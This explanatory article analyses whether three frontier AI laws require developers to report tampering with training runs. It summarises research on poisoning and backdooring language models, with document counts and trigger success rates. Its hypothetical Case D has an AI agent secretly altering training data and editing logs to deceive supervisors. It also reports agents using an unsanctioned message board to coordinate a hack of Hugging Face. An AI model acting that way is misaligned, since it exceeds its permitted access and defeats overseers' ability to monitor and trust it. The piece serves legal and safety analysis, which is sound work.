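# Do frontier AI safety laws require a report when a training run is tampered with?

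## Training-run tampering and the three reporting laws

California, New York and the European Union each have a law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority. California's is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's is the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way for developers to meet its reporting requirement.

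Training-run tampering means any unauthorized change to the data, code, settings or saved weights of a model while its developer is training it. An employee with a grudge can do it, and so can a stranger who posts doctored text online that the developer later collects. The tampering may ruin the model or leave it with a hidden flaw, quite possibly without harming anyone outside the company. All three laws define a reportable incident largely by the harm it does, so it is unclear whether a developer who catches the tampering in time has to report it.

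### Inside a training run

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. The weights are close to random when training starts. During the stage called pretraining, software feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's prediction for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Most of the text comes from the public web.

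A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in several stages, together called post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference training then moves it toward the kind of answer that people rated higher, and reinforcement learning gives it tasks whose results a program can check. Pretraining takes most of the computing time. For the largest of the paper's three small models, it took four and a half days on 16 processors, while all the later stages together took about 17 hours on eight or fewer. Throughout training, the software saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, so that staff can resume after a crash or return to an earlier point if something looks wrong.

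The training data is the part of this process that an outsider can reach. In data poisoning, an attacker places material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase, appears in its input. Someone who poisons web text never has to enter the developer's systems, because the developer downloads the poisoned text.

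Changing the code or settings, by contrast, requires access. Insider sabotage is the misuse of legitimate access, whether by an engineer, an intern or an AI agent working for the company. Settings control things like how far the weights move at each step and which data the software loads, and a bad value can ruin weeks of computation. A small change may be harder to notice and leave the model slightly worse than it should be. Training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons, so staff may spend a long time looking for a bug before anyone suspects sabotage. That delay matters under any law whose deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident.

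Finally, an insider or intruder can tamper with weights most directly by altering or replacing a checkpoint. All later training then builds on the altered weights. Bad data and bad code also change the weights, but through the developer's own training process. This difference matters in California and New York, where one category of incident depends on whether weights were modified without authorization.

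### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known public case of insider sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media described a trainee who had injected code into a group of processors and altered parameters, then attended meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance confirmed on 19 October that it had dismissed an intern over such an incident in August (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, which handles advertising technology (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*).

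ByteDance disputed most of the rest. It called the rumoured loss of tens of millions of dollars, and the claim that 8,000 processors were involved, "seriously exaggerated", and it denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models. The $10 million figure in the headline of Rogelberg's article comes from the rumours. A month later, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company sued the intern in a Beijing court for RMB 8 million (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance alleged that the intern, a doctoral student, had tampered with the project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources.

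Almost everything known about the incident comes from ByteDance or from anonymous posts, so the size of the loss remains uncertain. It is more certain that the interference happened, since the company had little to gain by admitting it. The case is useful here mainly because the alleged saboteur had ordinary access and an ordinary grievance, and the damage stayed inside the company. ByteDance informed the intern's university, but the public learned of the incident only about two months after the dismissal, when rumours forced the company to make a statement. Frontier AI laws would be unlikely to cover a research project in an advertising team, but the method does not depend on the size of the model.

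### How many poisoned documents it takes

The evidence on poisoning by outsiders is experimental. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, the largest models would be the safest, because even a tenth of a percent of a frontier developer's data is an enormous amount of text to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They were mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and gave each about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training. They mixed 100, 250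 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the normal amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was deliberately harmless, designed to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, of what each model wrote with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and a roughly twentyfold dilution made almost no difference.

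Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught an existing model to comply with harmful requests when these were followed by a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate one, though how practical this would be is less well studied.

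People have since cited the number 250 more broadly than the experiment supports. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The pretraining experiments also stopped before post-training, and in a separate test, further training on clean text gradually eroded a backdoor. Two papers from 2026 address these open questions.

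One difficulty is getting the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text posted in a web page's public comments ends up in a training set. They simulated the postings to avoid contaminating real sites, and multiplied the probabilities of each step. Of 181,857 pages from a large public web crawl, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments inserted there, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. The overall chance is therefore about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to land 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider that within the reach of automated posting, but it is still much more work than writing 250 web pages.

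The other study tested whether a dangerous backdoor survives the rest of training. Hu and colleagues, half of them Anthropic fellows and half Anthropic staff, poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They then trained each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using clean data at every later stage. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned and the more effective kind of trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rarer kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. The poisoned models scored within about a point of clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so routine capability testing would not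 have exposed them.

The dose was far larger than in the 2025 study, though, since 0.1% is roughly half a million documents by the paper's ratios. With 2,500 documents and the rarer trigger, the largest model still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 250, the rate was zero at all three model sizes, each tested in a single run. So 250 documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, but there is no evidence yet that they can plant a harmful action that lasts through post-training.

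The evidence is also mixed on whether larger model size favors the attacker. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with each increase in size. Graf and colleagues, who had planted a mild preference for one company over its competitor, found that larger models lost more of it in fine-tuning. The smallest kept about 40% of the effect, and a model ten times larger kept under 15%. The most likely explanation is that the backdoor's trigger seldom appears in clean post-training data, so the backdoor isn't corrected, whereas ordinary examples often counteract a general preference. Nobody has tested this directly, and all the models studied were far smaller than frontier models. To interpret the laws, it is enough to know that outsiders can feasibly poison a model and that a developer who finds a backdoor before release was probably looking for one.

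### The three laws

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. Its reporting duty covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above a threshold of computing power. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial archive copy, these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can report through the same channel. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office will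 publish a yearly summary without names. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also, among other things, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework (a document on how they manage catastrophic risk). A legislative finding at the start of the act describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", which is some evidence that the drafters had deployed models in mind.

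Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the amendment brought the act close to California's law, with the same thresholds and a matching list of critical safety incidents. The act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York. Their developers will report such incidents to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, in most cases within 72 hours, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties from large developers that fail to report. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 developers do not yet have to report under it.

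The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates many kinds of AI. Its duties for "general-purpose" models, which can serve as a base for many different products, have applied since 2 August 2025. Within this group, providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026, with powers that include demanding information, gaining access to a model and ordering its recall. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, adds detail that the Act lacks, including reporting deadlines that vary with the severity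 of the incident. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases cover most of the range from a spoiled experiment to a near miss. In each, the developer has revenue above $500 million and does business in California, New York and the EU. The model it is training will, when finished, be large enough for all three laws to apply. Nobody outside the company suffers any injury or loss.

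Case A resembles the ByteDance incident, but at frontier scale. An employee with a grievance alters the code and settings of a training run, which corrupts the model's weights. Engineers spend weeks looking for a bug before tracing the problem to the employee. The company abandons the run and deletes the model. It has lost millions of dollars' worth of computing time, far less than $1 billion.

In Case B, an outsider plants text on public websites, the developer's crawler collects it, and the model learns a backdoor from it. No one has broken into anything. The developer's testers find the backdoor after pretraining, before the model has reached any customers. The developer then removes the poisoned documents and trains again.

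In Case C, an insider plants a backdoor in a model by adding poisoned examples to its fine-tuning data. The model passes its tests and the company releases it. Weeks later, a colleague notices the examples in an old data set. The company withdraws the model and finds from its logs that nobody ever used the backdoor's trigger. For those weeks, however, anyone who knew the trigger could have used it on a model with a great many users.

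In Case D, a company assigns an AI agent, running on one of its own finished frontier models, to work on training the next one. The agent changes the training data without permission and edits the logs to hide the change from its supervisors. It does this during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke tampering, and an engineer discovers the altered logs while the new model is still in training. No developer has publicly described an incident quite like this, but agents have acted against their developer's wishes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an episode from the summer of 2026 in which agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

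## First check: whether a model still in training is covered

Under all three laws, whether a model is covered depends on how much computation is used to train it, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). The total grows over weeks or months of training, and tampering can happen before it reaches the legal threshold. A developer deciding whether to report must therefore first work out whether the law covers the unfinished model.

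### The thresholds in California and New York

SB 53 applies to any "frontier model", meaning a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that "was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens. By the same rule, the largest model in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues took about 2×10^22 operations, roughly 1/5,000 of the threshold.

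Both acts count the computing power used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" by the developer. If a company uses 9×10^25 operations on pretraining and then 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold halfway through the reinforcement learning. Neither act has a rule for wasted operations, such as those a developer discards when it goes back to an earlier checkpoint. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power that company itself "has used, or intends to use".

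Frontier developers of every size must report, but under both acts only "large" ones face penalties for failing to do so. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a small laboratory owned by a big corporation counts as large.

New York's act adds a geographical condition by covering only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. An unfinished model normally isn't deployed or operating anywhere, so whether it is covered depends on where it is developed. If a company's staff and data centres are all outside New York, an abandoned training run may fall outside the act even if the company sells its finished models to New Yorkers.

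### Two readings of "was trained"

A developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". It is unclear whether this covers an unfinished model, because the definition of a frontier model is in the past tense and a model early in its run has not yet used 10^26 operations. On a narrow reading, only operations already performed count, so a model becomes a frontier model on the day its total passes 10^26. On a broad reading, the developer's plans count too, so a model is a frontier model from the first day of a run that its developer intends to take past the threshold.

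The best argument for the broad reading comes from the definition of a frontier developer, which is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. Under this wording, a model counts as a frontier model once its training has begun. If only completed operations counted toward the 10^26 threshold, the words "intends to use" would have no effect. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect.

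A few other passages somewhat support the broad reading. Both acts define catastrophic risk to include risks from the "development" of a frontier model, and both require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, although a finished model can also be unreleased. The copy of SB 53 on AGORA ends with an instruction to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The New York act has no such instruction, but it forbids large developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Regulating the development of frontier models would be odd if a model became one only late in its development.

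There is also a reasonable case for the narrow reading. The drafters included planned training when they defined the developer but used the past tense for the model, and they may have intended the difference. On that reading, a company would take on a frontier developer's general duties, such as the duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, when it starts a big run, but it would not have to report incidents until a model of the regulated size exists. The drafters could also have used the wider term "foundation model", which covers models of any size and appears in the definition of critical safety incidents in SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers.

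The purpose of the threshold also favors the narrow reading. The threshold uses computing power as a rough measure of what a model can do. A finished model trained with 6×10^25 operations is outside both acts, and a half-trained model that has used the same number of operations is unlikely to be more dangerous.

The broad reading seems somewhat stronger based on the text alone, because it only stretches the words "was trained", while the narrow reading leaves "intends to use" with no effect. Whether the law's purpose also supports the broad reading depends largely on what the developer does next. If the developer repairs the run and continues, the tampered model will soon be a frontier model and the state has a reason to know about the tampering, but if the developer deletes the model, there is little left to monitor. A cautious developer would probably follow the broad reading, since at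 worst it would file a report that wasn't required.

California has a process that could settle whether a model still in training is covered. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year and recommend changes to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Among other things, the department must consider how early a person can tell that the act will apply to them, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". That requirement is mainly about developers, but the department could also recommend replacing "was trained" with something clearer.

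### The EU's lower threshold and longer lifecycle

The EU threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this, but it must prove that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. So a provider couldn't immediately escape those duties by arguing that sabotage had left its model too weak to be dangerous.

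The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Big training runs need a lot of planning, so developers usually know in advance roughly how much compute a run will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask them to estimate this before pretraining starts, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before its training begins. Neither American act requires a similar notice for individual models.

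A provider must keep assessing and reducing systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. Under the guidelines, the Commission considers the lifecycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run", which excludes small experimental runs before that. All later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The Code of Practice is consistent with this approach. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, signatories must have their safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which may be well before training ends.

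That would seem to bring unfinished models under the Act, but some of the Act's provisions suggest they are not covered. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and its definition of those models excludes ones used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that scraps a corrupted model could argue that it never placed the model on the market and so never became its provider. The Commission could reply that a duty to notify before training is complete makes sense only if the Act covers models in training.

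The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and enforcement has started. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One way to reconcile the texts is to read the duties as applying during training to any model that a developer is preparing for the market, and lapsing if the developer gives the model up. The lifecycle rule would then matter most for models that reach the market, because tampering months before release would still be part of their history.

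The result for a particular developer could depend on how it uses the model internally and how it recovers from the tampering. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market, even if it is never sold, when the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An unreleased model that runs a company's own engineering agents, as in Case D, might qualify. A developer that returns to a clean checkpoint and continues training is still working on the same model, but if it restarts pretraining from scratch, the replacement arguably has a new lifecycle, and the tampered model never reaches the market.

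The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the 10^25 presumption, the duty to notify, the definition of a general-purpose model or the exemption for research. The law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays many duties for high-risk AI systems, changes how the Commission assesses codes of practice, and widens the AI Office's powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

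The Commission can also still change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

### A run stopped at 6×10^25 operations

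Suppose a developer plans a pretraining run of 3×10^26 operations. An employee corrupts it, as in Case A, and the developer stops the run at 6×10^25, a fifth of the way through. The compute used by then is 60% of the American threshold and six times the European one.

Under the narrow reading of SB 53 and RAISE, no frontier model exists yet, so the developer has nothing to report about this run, however serious the sabotage. Under the broad reading, the planned compute total makes the model in training a frontier model, and the developer then checks whether the event fits one of the four categories of critical safety incident.

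Timing makes the narrow reading awkward. The run would have crossed 10^26 operations a third of the way through. Suppose the engineers had mistaken the corruption for an ordinary bug and let the run continue to 1.2×10^26 before they found the cause. The model would then have been a frontier model on any reading, with the effects of the sabotage still in its weights. Neither act specifies whether to count operations when the tampering occurs or when it is discovered. If the count is taken at discovery, a developer that detects sabotage quickly escapes a duty that a slower developer would have.

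In the EU, the developer should have notified the Commission before the run began, and the presumption of systemic risk applied once the run passed 10^25 floating-point operations, a thirtieth of the planned total. But it is unclear whether the AI Act's incident rules cover a model that its developer deleted before it came to market.

### Tampering with a later fine-tuning run

The answer is simpler when the tampering comes later. Suppose the developer has finished a model with 3×10^26 operations and begins a fine-tuning run of 2×10^24, which an insider corrupts halfway. The model "was trained" above the 10^26 threshold before the fine-tuning started, so it is covered under both readings of the American acts, even though the fine-tuning is less than 1% of the original run. Case C passes this check for the same reason, and so does Case D, where the agent runs on a finished frontier model.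 Case B passes if pretraining alone took the poisoned model beyond 10^26, and otherwise depends on the broad reading.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that fine-tunes its own model is still working on the same model. If an earlier version is already on the market, the developer will find it much harder to invoke the exclusion for models in development. When another company does the fine-tuning, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if, as a rough test, it uses more than a third of the original computing power, which here would be 10^26 operations. A customer who uses 2×10^24 operations is far below that threshold and takes on none of a provider's reporting duties. When a customer fine-tunes through the original developer's own service, who controls the weights may help determine which of the two has modified the model.

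### Voluntary reports below the threshold

Even if the narrow reading is correct, California's SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold, such as one whose training run was stopped at 6×10^25. The clause is clumsy because all four categories of critical safety incident refer to a "frontier model", so strictly no such incident can involve a smaller one. It makes sense only if it covers events that would qualify if the model were larger. The definition's other conditions, such as those about injury, presumably still apply. This drafting problem is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of "frontier model" elsewhere in the act.

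The New York act has no equivalent clause. In California, a voluntary report would probably stay confidential, because the exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports submitted under the section of the act that encourages voluntary reporting.

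## California: unauthorized modification of model weights

Once a developer has decided that SB 53 covers its model, it must compare the event with the act's four categories of critical safety incident. The first category concerns model weights and is the only one that mentions modification. In the copy of the code on Counsel Stack, a legal research website, it covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company, which in practice is theft. The act defines neither "unauthorized" nor "modification".

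Nobody gets hurt in the four test cases, so the injury condition alone probably excludes them. The rest of the wording still matters because it determines what the developer must do if someone gets hurt later. It would matter even more under the bills that drop the injury condition.

### An employee with valid credentials

Lawyers have long argued about whether an employee with a valid password can act without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorized access when he took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court reasoned that liability under the federal hacking statute depends on which parts of a computer a person may enter, not why they enter them. By analogy, an engineer who may open a model's checkpoints does not gain "unauthorized access" to them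 just by having a bad motive.

But SB 53 also applies "unauthorized" to modification, and being allowed to open a file doesn't authorize someone to damage it. Federal law makes causing damage without authorization a separate offence from unauthorized access. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who, upset about a colleague's dismissal, spent a weekend deleting his employer's files and disabling its backups. He argued that deleting files was part of his job. The court rejected this argument because his employer had never permitted him to do this damage.

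Neither decision controls how a California court would read SB 53, but the act's wording supports the same distinction. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized the bill. The drafters evidently thought that insiders could modify weights without authorization. If they meant only staff who break into systems that are closed to them, the provision would leave out the most obvious insider threat, since training engineers need wide access to do their jobs.

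The question is therefore probably whether the person had permission to make that particular change. An engineer who picks a bad setting by mistake was allowed to choose the setting, so the change is authorized, however much damage it does. The saboteur in Case A was allowed to edit the code only for the company's purposes, so the sabotage was unauthorized. It is harder to classify an engineer who skips a mandatory review to push through a change they sincerely think is an improvement. A court would probably look at the company's internal rules, so developers partly control what "unauthorized" means. For example, a company with no rule about who may add fine-tuning data would find it harder to call any addition unauthorized.

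### Whether poisoned data modifies the weights

Data poisoning raises a different problem because the attacker tampers only with text. The developer's own software then adjusts the weights based on that text, in a training run the developer ordered.

On a literal reading, the attacker has modified the data and the developer has modified the weights. The act's definition of "model weight" gives this some support. A weight is a number in a frontier model that "is adjusted through training" and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. If the developer runs the training, it has authorized that adjustment, whatever the data contained. An unauthorized modification would then be a change that someone makes outside the training process, or by running training without permission. The neighbouring words, access and exfiltration, fit this reading too. Courts often interpret a word in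 a list by the words around it, and people access or exfiltrate the weights themselves, usually by getting into the system that stores them.

On a causal reading, anyone who deliberately causes a change in the weights has modified them, whatever tool they used. Someone who poisons training data chooses the text for the effect it will have on the weights. The law treats a person who puts arsenic in a sugar bowl as the poisoner, even though the victim spoons it into the tea. Likewise, a developer that agrees to train on text from the web has not agreed to install a backdoor.

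The act's wording also gives the causal reading some support. Its count of a model's computing power includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and the word "other" implies that fine-tuning is itself a modification. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was more explicit. According to the text in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), it defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data" and listed it among the ways of modifying a model's capabilities. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, so the vocabulary may well have carried over, although a vetoed bill is weak evidence of what a later one means.

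These passages help more with fine-tuning than with pretraining. Fine-tuning changes a model that already exists, so there is a sound version to compare with the tampered one. Pretraining starts from nearly random weights, and SB 53 lists the "original training run" separately from later modifications. Each step of pretraining arguably modifies the weights left by the previous step, but this is a less natural use of "modification".

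The main difficulty with the causal reading is deciding what counts. Every page in the training data changes the weights a little, including spam, hoaxes and jokes written with no thought of AI. If any unwelcome influence counted, every large model would have undergone unauthorized modification many times. Limiting the category to deliberate attacks would solve this but doesn't fit the word "unauthorized", which refers to permission rather than intent. Nobody needs a developer's permission to post text on a public website, but an employee does need permission to add examples to the company's fine-tuning data. The causal reading is therefore easier to apply to the insider in Case C than to the outsider in Case B.

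Someone who opens a saved checkpoint and changes the numbers, or swaps the file for another, has modified the weights on either reading. The phrase "adjusted through training" does not exclude these edits, because it describes what kind of number a weight is and does not limit how someone might change it. A directly edited model could have exactly the same backdoor as one trained on poisoned data, but on the literal reading only the direct edit would count as a modification.

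Sabotage of code and settings falls in between. If the saboteur adds a line of code that writes random noise into the weights every thousand steps, the code does what a person could have done by hand, and even the literal reading should cover it. If the saboteur makes the weights move ten times too far at each step, the company's normal procedure still computes every change, though badly, so the literal reading may not cover it. Treating the two cases differently would be hard to justify, since the same employee used the same access to wreck the model in both.

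The causal reading therefore seems better when insiders tamper with code, settings or fine-tuning data, but the literal reading is at least as strong when outsiders publish poisoned text. No court appears to have ruled on either question.

### Whether the injury condition applies to modification

Someone could try to argue that only exfiltration has to cause an injury, so unauthorized access and modification would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. The definition refers to "the model weights of a frontier model that results in death or bodily injury". Under a convention known as the rule of the last antecedent, a limiting phrase normally attaches to the nearest words that it can sensibly modify. Courts are readier to apply the phrase to a whole list when a comma sets it off, and there is no comma before "that results".

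The grammar makes this difficult. The injury condition does not fit the nearest noun, "frontier model", because injuries result from events. Nor does it fit "weights", which is plural, while the verb "results" is singular. The condition must therefore apply to the events at the start of the sentence, and there is no obvious reason to limit it to the last of them. The commas also favor the wider reading. The one after "exfiltration of" closes the list, so everything that follows, including the injury condition, applies equally to access, modification and exfiltration. Courts also have the series-qualifier canon, under which a phrase at the end of a list of parallel items applies to all of them.

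Limiting the condition to exfiltration would also be strange, because a developer would have to report an employee who looked at the weights without permission, but not a foreign government that stole them, unless the theft led to an injury. Commentators have generally assumed that the condition covers the whole list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for example, summarizes the category as "unauthorized tampering with a model that causes serious harm".

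SB 53 defines a critical safety incident a second time in its whistleblower rules, where the definition helps determine which employees are protected. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) quotes a version of the weights category that includes "damage to, or loss of, property". Case A might fit that wording, since the company lost a valuable model to the sabotage, but the duty to report incidents to the state uses the narrower definition. The two are easy to confuse, and *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, appears to quote the whistleblower wording when explaining incident reports. Because the drafters included property damage in only one definition, it would be hard to argue that "bodily injury" in the other extends to a ruined training run.

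### How the injury condition entered the bill

SB 1047 would have required developers to report some events that had not yet harmed anyone. It defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The risk had to increase in one of four ways, two of which were unauthorized access to the weights and a critical failure of a developer's controls, including controls on who could modify a model. Case C would probably have qualified if the backdoor could contribute to such a harm, because an insider got past those controls and the company released the modified model. Case A probably would not have qualified, because a ruined model that the company deletes doesn't make a critical harm more likely.

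In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended a system for reporting incidents. They pointed to other fields in which governments learn of "medical complications, equipment malfunctions, near misses, and other unforeseen hazards", a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. The experts evidently saw some value in hearing about near misses, but they were writing about systems already in use.

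SB 53 initially went further than SB 1047 on tampering. The text of 8 July 2025 classed any unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a foundation model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if it caused no harm or risk. This was probably deliberate, because the same text made a loss of control reportable only if it caused death, injury or financial damage. The amendments that Wiener agreed with the committee that month did not change the weights category. Under that version, a developer would have had to report Case C, and probably Case A if the model was large enough, on the causal reading of "modification".

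The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the July bill. In a letter quoted in the committee's July analysis, they called its main definitions, including that of critical safety incidents, "vague and contradictory". They also complained that developers could not report on incidents in systems that other companies controlled, and wanted the state to "focus on actual risks and harms". The letter contained no specific request to limit the provision on tampering with weights to cases that caused injury.

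That condition appeared on 5 September, a week before the final votes, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. Wiener's communications director told the paper that the late changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic had provided technical assistance, and Wiener had talked with TechNet, one of the trade groups that opposed the bill unless he amended it. Neither fact is evidence that Anthropic or TechNet asked for the injury condition. When the paper asked who had made individual edits and why, Wiener could not recall many of the details, and a spokesperson said his staff were "unable to answer these questions".

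The official record gives only a general reason for narrowing the bill. The bill had changed so much on the Assembly floor that it went back to the privacy committee for a hearing on 11 September, as the chair explained in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's new analysis listed several ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including limiting certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". There is no public record of who proposed that limit.

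The analysis also helps to interpret the final text, because California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous. It describes harm as a limit on whole categories and does not suggest that the limit applies only to theft. Together with the July text, this makes it very hard to argue that unauthorized modification is reportable without an injury.

Critics of the change focused on theft. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilization, called exfiltration a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. The article did not discuss an insider who corrupts a model without stealing it. Modification may have received little separate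 attention because it appeared in the same sentence as theft.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but the state concluded that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold under SB 53's final definitions, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

### The four cases

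None of the four cases is reportable under the weights category, because none of them involves death or bodily injury. They differ in how many of the other conditions they meet.

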